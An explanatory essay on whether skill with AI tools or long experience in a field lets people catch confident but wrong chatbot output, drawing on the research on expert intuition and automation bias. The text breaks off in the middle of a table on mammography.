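# Can AI fluency replace experience in telling when confident AI output is wrong?

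## The question, its terms and how error-catching is measured

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write legal memos, medical advice and market analyses that sound like the work of someone who knows the subject. People can now hand in competent-looking work in fields they have never practised. Some of that work is wrong, and it is an open question whether noticing the errors takes skill with AI tools or judgement that comes only from years in the field.

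One example comes from electrosurgery, in which the surgeon cuts tissue with a high-frequency electric current. The current enters the body at the tip of the instrument and leaves through a return electrode, a pad on the patient's skin. ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and the answer was yes. Following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns, according to *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI's announcement of its 2026 hazard list.

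An operating-room nurse would probably have questioned the words "shoulder blade". *Electrosurgery*, a model hospital policy from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, calls for placing the pad over a large muscle with a good blood supply and never over a bony prominence. The pad spreads the current across a wide area of skin, and where contact is poor, the current concentrates in a smaller patch and heats it. A reader who doesn't know the rule sees a confident answer about a broad, flat part of the back and can't detect the mistake from the wording. Polish, meaning how finished and confident a text looks, may even make people less careful. In conversations with its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that users questioned the reasoning less often when the output was a finished document or program.

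### AI fluency, and the ability it takes for granted

Many universities and companies now try to prevent such mistakes by teaching people to use AI tools well. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), written for higher education, is a common basis for this teaching. Rick Dakan teaches creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design, and Joseph Feller teaches information systems at University College Cork. They worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to turn the framework into free online courses, which had over 90,000 enrolments by the end of 2025.

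Dakan and Feller define AI fluency as the ability to work "effectively, efficiently, ethically, and safely" with AI, and divide it into four competencies. Delegation means deciding whether to use AI, which tool to use, and how to split a task between person and machine. Description means telling the system what the user wants, including the steps it should take and how it should behave. Discernment means judging the system's output. Diligence means taking responsibility for the result, which includes disclosing the use of AI and checking the facts before vouching for them.

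The difficulty lies in discernment, which Dakan and Feller define as "accurately assessing the usefulness of AI outputs". To assess an answer about return electrodes accurately, a person must already know where return electrodes go, or know how to find out. Dakan and Feller list what a discerning user does, such as judging quality and relevance and spotting weaknesses, but they do not explain how anyone becomes able to do this in an unfamiliar field. If fluency includes accurate discernment, then fluent users catch errors by definition, and an employer still doesn't know whether training will produce such users.

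Anthropic comes close to conceding in its own course, *AI Fluency*, that finding errors takes knowledge of the subject. In the lesson on discernment, learners practise on a topic they already know well, such as depth of field in photography. They ask Claude for three explanations of it, look for errors, and then discuss what knowledge let them find the errors and how someone without it might struggle. The exercise is sensible, but it trains people to apply expertise they already have, and many people turn to AI for topics on which they have none.

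Other definitions settle the question without evidence, in opposite directions. Ohio State's *The AI Fluency Framework* describes a fluent person as "bilingual at depth" in AI and in a domain of work, so fluency already includes field knowledge. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* defines fluency as "the ability to use and manage AI tools", which doesn't include judging the output. Evidence can bear on the question only if AI fluency means something in between, namely skill at choosing what to delegate, at prompting and iterating, and at questioning the output, without assuming that the questioning succeeds.

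Suppose a hospital manager who is fluent in this sense had asked ECRI's question. In the operating room the manager is a novice, meaning someone with little practice in the field of the task, however senior elsewhere. The manager picks a strong model, describes the operation and the patient, asks for reasons, and asks whether the model is sure. These are good practices, but they may never bring up the issue of bone. Checking the answer against a professional guideline would reveal it at once, because the rule takes one line. So a novice who checked everything could be safe. The nurse has the advantage of recognizing the shoulder blade as a warning sign, while the manager must either check every sentence or guess which ones need checking.

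### What practice adds

Experiential expertise is judgement that a person acquires in a field through long practice with feedback. Much of it is tacit knowledge, meaning things practitioners can do or recognise but cannot fully state as rules. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how.

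AORN has written down the nurse's rule about bone, so a case from Australia illustrates tacit knowledge better. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government that contained apparent AI-generated errors. The researcher Chris Rudge noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at Sydney University, with a book outside that field. Rudge told Fortune (2025) that "I instantaneously knew" the book was either an invention or a remarkably well-kept secret. That judgement came before the reasons for it, which were that Rudge had never heard of the book and that it sounded preposterous. Anyone could have found the error by checking a library catalogue, but an outsider would have had no particular reason to check a book attributed to a real professor.

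People disagree about how much of this knowledge has to stay tacit. In a Coursera course on AI fluency for teachers, participants work on making "tacit disciplinary knowledge explicit" by writing down the quality criteria of their own discipline. If they could do that completely, a novice with the list would judge as well as they do, and only the person writing the list would need years of practice. If Polanyi was right, the list will always leave out some of what they know. Years in a job also produce reliable judgement only if the work gives usable feedback.

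### Four positions

Employers come closest to holding that AI fluency is enough. In a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 71% preferred an applicant with AI skills to a more experienced one without them (Fortune, 2025). A recruiter quoted in *Inside the AI boom* (Miller, 2026) says employers increasingly value AI skills, curiosity and adaptability over years of experience. None of this is an argument that AI skills help people catch errors, since a hiring manager may just want faster work. But preferring the less experienced candidate makes sense only if the firm can do without the missing experience, including any skill at catching errors that came with it.

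Employers are asking for AI fluency much more often, but from a low base. McKinsey found that requests for it in US job postings had grown sevenfold in two years, faster than for any other skill, and a companion report put the growth in Europe at fivefold since 2023. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 4.2% of postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025, including those for machine-learning specialists. The requirement has nonetheless spread beyond technical work. According to The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026), candidates for non-technical roles now have to show how they would use the tools. *AI Fluency is Now Crucial for Hiring Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which a significant number of businesses wanted to hire for AI fluency but did not know how to do it well.

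Asking candidates how good they are will not help much. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working American adults, commissioned by the software company WalkMe, in which 90% felt confident using AI, while 24.6% said that it works on the first try. A person can be confident of succeeding on the third attempt, so the two numbers do not quite show overconfidence, although WalkMe's chief executive reads them that way. Researchers have to score people's actual judgements to measure calibration, which is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

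Professional bodies and teachers tend to hold the second position, that catching errors takes experience in the field. Marcus Schabacker, the physician who heads ECRI, said of chatbots that "the algorithms cannot replace the expertise, education, and experience of medical professionals". ECRI's practical advice is more mixed. It tells users to learn the tools' limitations, which is part of fluency, and to verify output with a knowledgeable source, which means relying on someone else's expertise.

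Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, makes the fuller case. A proof can look coherent and still contain a false lemma (an intermediate result on which later steps depend) or lack a hypothesis that the theorem needs. To notice the error, a reader must recognise that the output does not fit the definitions, and Glickenstein regards this as mathematical judgement, which prompting skill does not supply. Good prompts help, in this account, but someone still has to evaluate the answer. Glickenstein allows that verification routines may make some AI-supported tasks safer, so the disagreement with the first position is partly about which tasks are being considered.

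The third position is that neither fluency nor experience reliably protects people from accepting wrong AI output. Its support comes more from experiments than from people who argue for it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, summarize earlier work by saying that people over-rely on automation and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's advice without enough checking and so adopting its errors. They have documented it in trained professionals since long before chatbots.

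A case from Google shows how hard it is to tell whether such episodes favour experience or AI fluency. Google's medical model, Med-Gemini, produced a finding about the "basilar ganglia", a part of the brain that does not exist. According to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, nobody at Google caught the error in the research paper introducing the model or in the accompanying blog post. Bryan Moore, a neurologist with expertise in AI, caught it. The case favours experience in that people highly skilled in AI missed the error and a specialist found it. But Moore has both kinds of knowledge, and The Verge raised the concern that a doctor reading an AI report in a clinic might miss the same phrase.

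The fourth position is that machines will do the checking, and users' own ability to detect errors will matter less and less. Dong and colleagues built EduPanel, a set of three AI agents that scores teaching videos. In one case, a video on cell division, it detected that the narrator had placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 human raters in the study had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The raters' teaching experience did not make them biologists, so the example can also support the case for field experience. Dong and colleagues recommend using EduPanel to assist experts, not replace them.

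### Sensitivity, suspicion and false alarms

Dong and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the AI's mistakes, and their results show why counting caught errors is not enough. The 12 raters, all graduates recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten dimensions without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, marked their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones at least two points away from the original.

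If an agreement mark of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the gross errors, which were four points off, and 29% of the mild ones, which were two points off.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, uses the two percentages to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion separately. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, usually a stronger one if the output is wrong. Because impressions vary among both correct and wrong outputs, the theory represents them as two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how strong an impression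 of wrongness must be before the reviewer rejects the output. General suspicion lowers the criterion without changing sensitivity.

The arithmetic for the EduPanel raters is short. If they rejected 10% of correct outputs, their criterion lay 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the "correct" curve. If they rejected 44% of wrong outputs, it lay 0.15 above the centre of the "wrong" curve. The centres are therefore 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.13 apart. In general form,

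d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs flagged),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

A second reviewer with the same d′ of 1.13 is no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but is more distrustful and so catches 80% of errors instead of 44%. To catch 80%, this reviewer has to set the criterion 0.84 below the centre of the "wrong" curve, which is only 0.29 above the centre of the "correct" one. About 39% of correct outputs lie beyond that point, and the reviewer rejects them all.

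The number of extra false alarms for each extra catch depends on how common errors are. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 wrong ones. The first reviewer catches 22 of the 50 and also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. The second catches 40 and flags about 367 correct ones. That is about 15 extra false alarms for each of the 18 extra catches, and somebody has to spend time on each false alarm. A third reviewer, who catches 80% while keeping false alarms at 10%, would need a d′ of about 2.12.

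| Reviewer | d′ | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Justified flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduPanel raters' rates | 1.13 | 44% | 10% | 117 | 22 |
| More suspicious | 1.13 | 80% | 39% | 407 | 40 |
| More sensitive | 2.12 | 80% | 10% | 135 | 40 |

Better models make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because a smaller share of the flags are justified. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the first reviewer would still raise about 102 flags, but only about 2 would be justified, and anyone in that job would be tempted to stop flagging.

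The figure of 1.13 is approximate because it assumes that the two curves have the same width and comes from rates pooled over 12 people. Those people surely differed in how suspicious they were, and pooling across such differences usually makes d′ look somewhat lower than it is for a typical individual. Dong and colleagues report a second measure that allows a rough check. In 77% of comparisons, a planted error drew less agreement than a correct output, which implies a d′ of about 1.04 under the same assumptions.

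Errors were also easier to catch in the study than they would be in most offices. The raters had formed their own view before they saw the AI's, and the researchers had dropped any planted error that a person could not verify from the video itself. They would therefore have excluded the return-electrode mistake, which takes outside knowledge to spot. The study had no comparison group of novices or of skilled AI users, so it cannot show what experience or fluency contributes.

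Only an experiment that includes both correct and wrong outputs can tell whether AI fluency raises sensitivity (d′) or only suspicion. A course in AI fluency teaches people that models make things up and that a confident tone doesn't prove an answer right. Someone who takes this to heart will reject more outputs, right and wrong alike, and will catch more errors with no gain in sensitivity. But fluency might also raise sensitivity, because someone who knows that models often invent references, for instance, can check references closely and leave the rest alone. Experience needs the same test, because a veteran who distrusts every machine will catch most of its errors but will also reject a good deal of sound advice. An experiment that uses only correct outputs would make deference, which means following the AI whether it is right or wrong, look like good judgement.

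## When long practice produces reliable intuition

In some fields, people with long experience judge far better than beginners, and in others hardly better at all. The usual explanation comes from Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009). The two psychologists had spent years on opposite sides of the question. Gary Klein had studied professionals with impressively good intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

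### Fire commanders

Klein's side of the argument began in 1985 with firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 moments when an officer could have acted in more than one way. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised the situation as a typical one and known what to do. The researchers had expected to hear about hard choices, but many officers did not feel that they had decided anything.

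The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, that match a pattern learned from earlier fires. The pattern includes a typical action and expectations about what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, then goes ahead with it, adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next most typical one. The commander never has to compare two options side by side.

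In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but imagined turning her over to attach it and decided that was too dangerous. A second kind of strap had the same drawback. The commander then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and sent for one. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made for sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers, fortunately into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but hadn't thought of it at the time because fire crews no longer saw ropes as rescue tools.

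Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide, not how often they are right, so their interviews can't show that the intuitions were reliable. They do show how an expert notices that something is wrong. One officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The officer didn't know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers concluded that "the mismatch was the cue", because the heat, noise and effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. Chris Rudge was probably reacting to a similar mismatch when he saw the misattributed law book in the Deloitte report.

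### What a chess master sees

Research on chess had already suggested what such patterns consist of. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. The players saw each position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

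So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember a label for each. Short-term memory holds only about five labels, but five chunks of four or five pieces cover most of the board. In related work, they estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. The sample of three players was very small, and a later study corrected one result. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reported that better players do remember random positions better, presumably because even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance.

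The master in the 1973 experiment also complained of positions that looked "unreasonable", so the same store of patterns apparently helps a player notice what doesn't belong. Herbert Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a definition that both Kahneman and Klein accept.

Experts can sometimes put these patterns into words, with help. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases, identified a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature, and then wrote a training programme for new nurses. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with 20 years on adult wards might well have misread them. Other knowledge is harder to put into words. A roof that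 is about to give way feels spongy underfoot, but to a beginner every roof feels spongy, and Klein and colleagues saw no way to describe the difference to someone who had not walked on both kinds.

### Formulas that beat the experts

Kahneman's tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as success at college or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the judges' information but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 of them, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65.

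Much of the error in expert judgement comes from inconsistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, then fitted a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It gave the test scores roughly the same weights as the clinician did but, unlike the clinician, applied them the same way every time.

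As a young psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The interviews gave him a strong feeling that he knew how each candidate would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling returned with the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

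Kahneman and Klein concluded that their two traditions had studied different kinds of work. Reliable intuition requires an environment with regular cues, meaning stable relations between what a person can observe and what happens next. It also requires long practice with quick, clear feedback. Buildings give signs before they collapse, and fire commanders see enough fires to learn them. Practice can't teach a trader to predict share prices from public information, because prices would already reflect anything that information could predict. Cues can be regular without making outcomes certain. The odds in poker are stable, so players can learn them, even though good players still lose many hands.

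A 1992 review by James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experts perform. Those who did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, it has been settled since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

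Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked" and those with accurate feedback "kind". Hogarth's example was an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but didn't wash hands between patients, so the predictions came true because the doctor was spreading the disease.

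The doctor presumably felt very sure, but Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling sure is poor evidence that an intuition is right. People have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky or baseless one. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, and much less on its quality. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by asking whether the environment has regular cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

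### Errors without the usual signs

An experienced professional's intuition may be unreliable when reviewing a chatbot's work, even in a field with regular cues, because the professional learned those cues from people's mistakes. People who don't know a subject tend to show it in several places at once, such as by misusing a term, skipping a standard step, or being vague at the difficult point. A language model can avoid all of these mistakes and still get the central fact wrong.

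In a mild example from *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), the sociologist Harry Collins asked ChatGPT who Harry Collins was and received a convincing answer that listed six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people. The style of the answer gave no hint of which books were real, but Collins could tell because he knew which books he had written. This was an early model, and newer ones may well do better on this question.

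Experts also rely on cues about the author. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves, and asked why they would not follow it up. The author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists granted that "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists their reasons for ignoring it. They had never heard of the journal or the author. The author had achieved little in science, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. Something about the style seemed wrong, and the paper read like a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a sort long out of date. A chatbot's answer has no journal, author or circle of colleagues to judge, so only the reasons about style and content could still apply. Style may not help either if the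 model has learned to write like a good paper.

Cues in the content itself should still work. A return electrode on the shoulder blade is wrong whoever recommends it, and an operating-room nurse will react to that advice from a chatbot as they would from a trainee. Cues about the writer may not carry over. A law partner may have learned over 20 years that a well-organised memo comes from a careful associate, who has probably checked the cases too. That lesson was sound for associates, but applying it to a language model could make the partner less careful than someone who had never learned it. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, reviewing AI output may be a fraction of the job that the professional has not practised, and they will not necessarily notice the difference. Experts first showed automation bias with machines whose output was much less persuasive than prose.

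How much experience helps therefore depends on the kind of error. The master in Chase and Simon's experiment was uneasy about unreasonable positions, but would probably have found it harder to notice a single pawn one square out of place in a normal position. Many AI errors seem to be small mistakes of this kind in otherwise normal output.

### Could heavy use train an eye for AI errors?

People who use AI all day may develop an intuition for its mistakes. If so, AI fluency would include an ability to detect errors. This is plausible because some AI errors follow patterns. Collins and Thorne describe one they call overshadowing, in which a model may give the standard answer to a problem people have written a great deal about, even when a small change in the question makes that answer nonsense. A user who knows this can look hardest at whatever is unusual about the case. *More problems of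 large language models* (2026) sorts such failures into 13 kinds, with an example of each, and one could teach from a list like that. Some skills also take less than a decade to learn. Children, for example, learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either.

The main obstacle to reliable intuition is a lack of feedback on missed errors. Suppose a user reviews the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, 50 of them wrong, and catches errors at the rate of the EduPanel raters. The user becomes suspicious of 117 outputs, checks them all, and finds that 22 were wrong and 95 were fine. That is useful practice in avoiding false alarms. But the other 28 errors are among the 883 outputs that looked right, and the user doesn't check those and so doesn't learn of the errors. Because the user knows only about the errors they caught, years of such work could produce great confidence and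 little improvement. The only remedy is to check a sample of the outputs that seem fine.

The patterns also go out of date. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show with three doors. A year or so later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne then made up a new variant, on which a panel of models again answered very differently from a panel of people, and predicted that this difference would soon disappear too. They attribute such changes to new human writing about the puzzles, or to fixes made by hand, and deny that the models reason any better. That explanation is open to dispute, but why the pattern ended doesn't matter to a user who had learned to distrust answers of this type. Chess players can spend ten years learning patterns because the rules stay the same, but someone learning the patterns in a language model's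 output may have months, with fewer mistakes to learn from as models improve.

Practice is more likely to produce reliable intuition in work where errors show up quickly. When a programmer accepts bad code, it often fails within minutes, though subtler faults can stay hidden for a long time. A manager who accepts a bad market analysis may never find out, or may find out two years later, when many other things could explain the poor result. To learn whether spotting AI errors is a skill separate from subject knowledge, researchers would have to train people on one model's outputs with immediate feedback, then test them on a newer model's outputs in an unfamiliar field.

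### Learning the language without the practice

People with years in a field have usually both done the work and talked with others who do it, and the talking may be what matters for judging what people write. Collins and Evans, in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it with those who do. Collins began a long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and in 2000 had a heated technical argument with the director of the LIGO detector project over whether the team understood the noise in its instruments. Yet a review in American Scientist pointed out that Collins could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

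Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, claim that someone who has learned a field's language but never practised it can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" goes further, holding that in principle no test using language alone could tell the two apart. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that it is hard to test, because it requires people who have had every chance to learn the language and no chance to practise. They tested whether blind people, who had lived all their lives among talk about seeing, could pass for sighted in conversation. They expected to find the point at which the hypothesis failed, but didn't find it.

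If they are right, a hospital administrator who has spent 15 years in meetings with surgeons might notice the misplaced electrode without ever having held an instrument. That would weaken the case for practice, but it wouldn't much help a newcomer who is good with AI, because interactional expertise also takes long immersion. Conversation with a chatbot probably couldn't supply that immersion. Collins and Thorne argue that models learn from written text, while experts share much of what they know about new research only in speech. Their objection is weaker for settled knowledge, such as where to put an electrode. But a person who learns a field from a chatbot also learns the chatbot's mistakes, and will then have trouble noticing them.

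Neither credentials nor long experience is enough to identify an expert. After the Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, local sheep farmers knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that government scientists did not, and the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans mention people with huge experience of drawing up astrological charts. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, no amount of practice makes their predictions reliable, because the positions of the planets are not a valid cue to anyone's future.

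### What a novice can go on

A novice who can't judge the content can try to judge the source. For cases where two experts contradict each other, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments by experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The novice could instead try to settle the disputed question directly, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this "extremely unpromising", since training gives the experts a large advantage.

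Arguments give a novice limited help because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still see whether one side of a debate answers every objection while the other has no reply. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed because of "stylistic polish", which is not a sign of expertise. Language models write with this polish whether their answers are right or wrong.

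Agreement among experts counts only so far as they are independent, and Goldman shows this with a short calculation. Suppose expert X endorses 80% of true claims in the field and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement of a claim H then multiplies the odds that H is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change by a further factor of

P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false).

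If Y is as good as X and judges independently, this factor is also 4, and a claim that started at even odds goes from 80% to 94% probable. If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that this argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general. Still, a user who asks the same chatbot the same question three times should not count the answers as three independent judgments.

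Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Nobody without training can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can establish that without learning astronomy. People can check an AI model's record in the same way in fields where the answers eventually become known.

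However, a track record is less useful for finding a particular error. Goldman's novice is choosing between two experts, while a chatbot user has usually chosen already and needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Knowing that the model is right 95% of the time in some field helps the user decide roughly how suspicious to be, but it doesn't help identify the wrong 5%.

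## Pilots, mammogram readers and quiz-takers who followed a wrong machine

Airline pilots had to decide when to doubt a usually reliable machine decades before chatbots. By the 1990s, cockpit computers navigated, calculated fuel-efficient routes and announced faults, while the crew spent much of the flight watching them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs. People are poor at watching displays on which almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill to take over, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get the least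 practice.

### False fire warnings in the cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. For example, a user who reads only a chatbot's summary of a contract may never learn of a dangerous clause that the summary left out. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a user puts the return electrode on the shoulder blade because a chatbot said to.

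Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots for both kinds of error in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alert system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today (2000).

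The pilots had some reason to act on the warning. An unnecessary shutdown loses one engine, while an ignored fire could destroy the aircraft, so a pilot should act on fairly weak evidence. But the pilots also had other evidence available, and Mosier and colleagues found that when they later described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Klein's fire commanders sensed danger when something did not match the pattern they knew. The pilots may instead have taken the pattern from the warning and filled in the missing parts from their own knowledge of engine fires.

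Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain the result better than blind faith in the computer. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may find it easier to believe they missed something than that the system is wrong. Almost all the participants followed the false fire warning despite their professional experience, but the trial can't show whether novices would have done worse, because it included only professionals.

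Skitka measured the effect of an aid more directly, in a simpler simulation with 80 students. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Even so, the aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

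In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had a lesson on errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, much as a course in AI fluency warns people about relying on chatbots. Students who had the lesson followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. The lesson had no effect on errors of omission. Ordering students to verify, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction and adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka did not report how often the students ignored correct instructions, so the lesson may have made them better at recognizing wrong instructions or only more suspicious of all instructions.

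Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little while busy with other tasks. Training can still reduce errors without preventing them. Skitka's lesson reduced one kind by about a third, but the students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

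### Radiologists with wrong advice

Mammography offers a better test of experience because researchers have compared stronger and weaker readers on the same images. In a British study from the early 2000s, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms twice, once with and once without a program that marked suspicious areas. On average, the program made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* and found that the program helped some readers and hindered others. They measured each reader's skill without the program as the share of cancers the reader recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases the reader recalled. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers detected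 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

The program had correctly marked only four of those 15 cancers. A reader reassured by the absence of a mark will make errors of omission in such cases. The best readers also had more correct detections to lose, since without the program they detected 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on six people and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. The six people's high scores may also have been partly luck, which would not have carried over to their readings with the program. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much. If the loss of that luck were the only cause, the six would probably have scored between 29% and 40% with the program. They scored about 26%, but with so few readings the difference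 could be chance.

That study ranked readers by measured skill, whereas Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared radiologists by experience in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

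| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct AI rating | Accuracy with wrong AI rating | Fall in points | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 0.2 |
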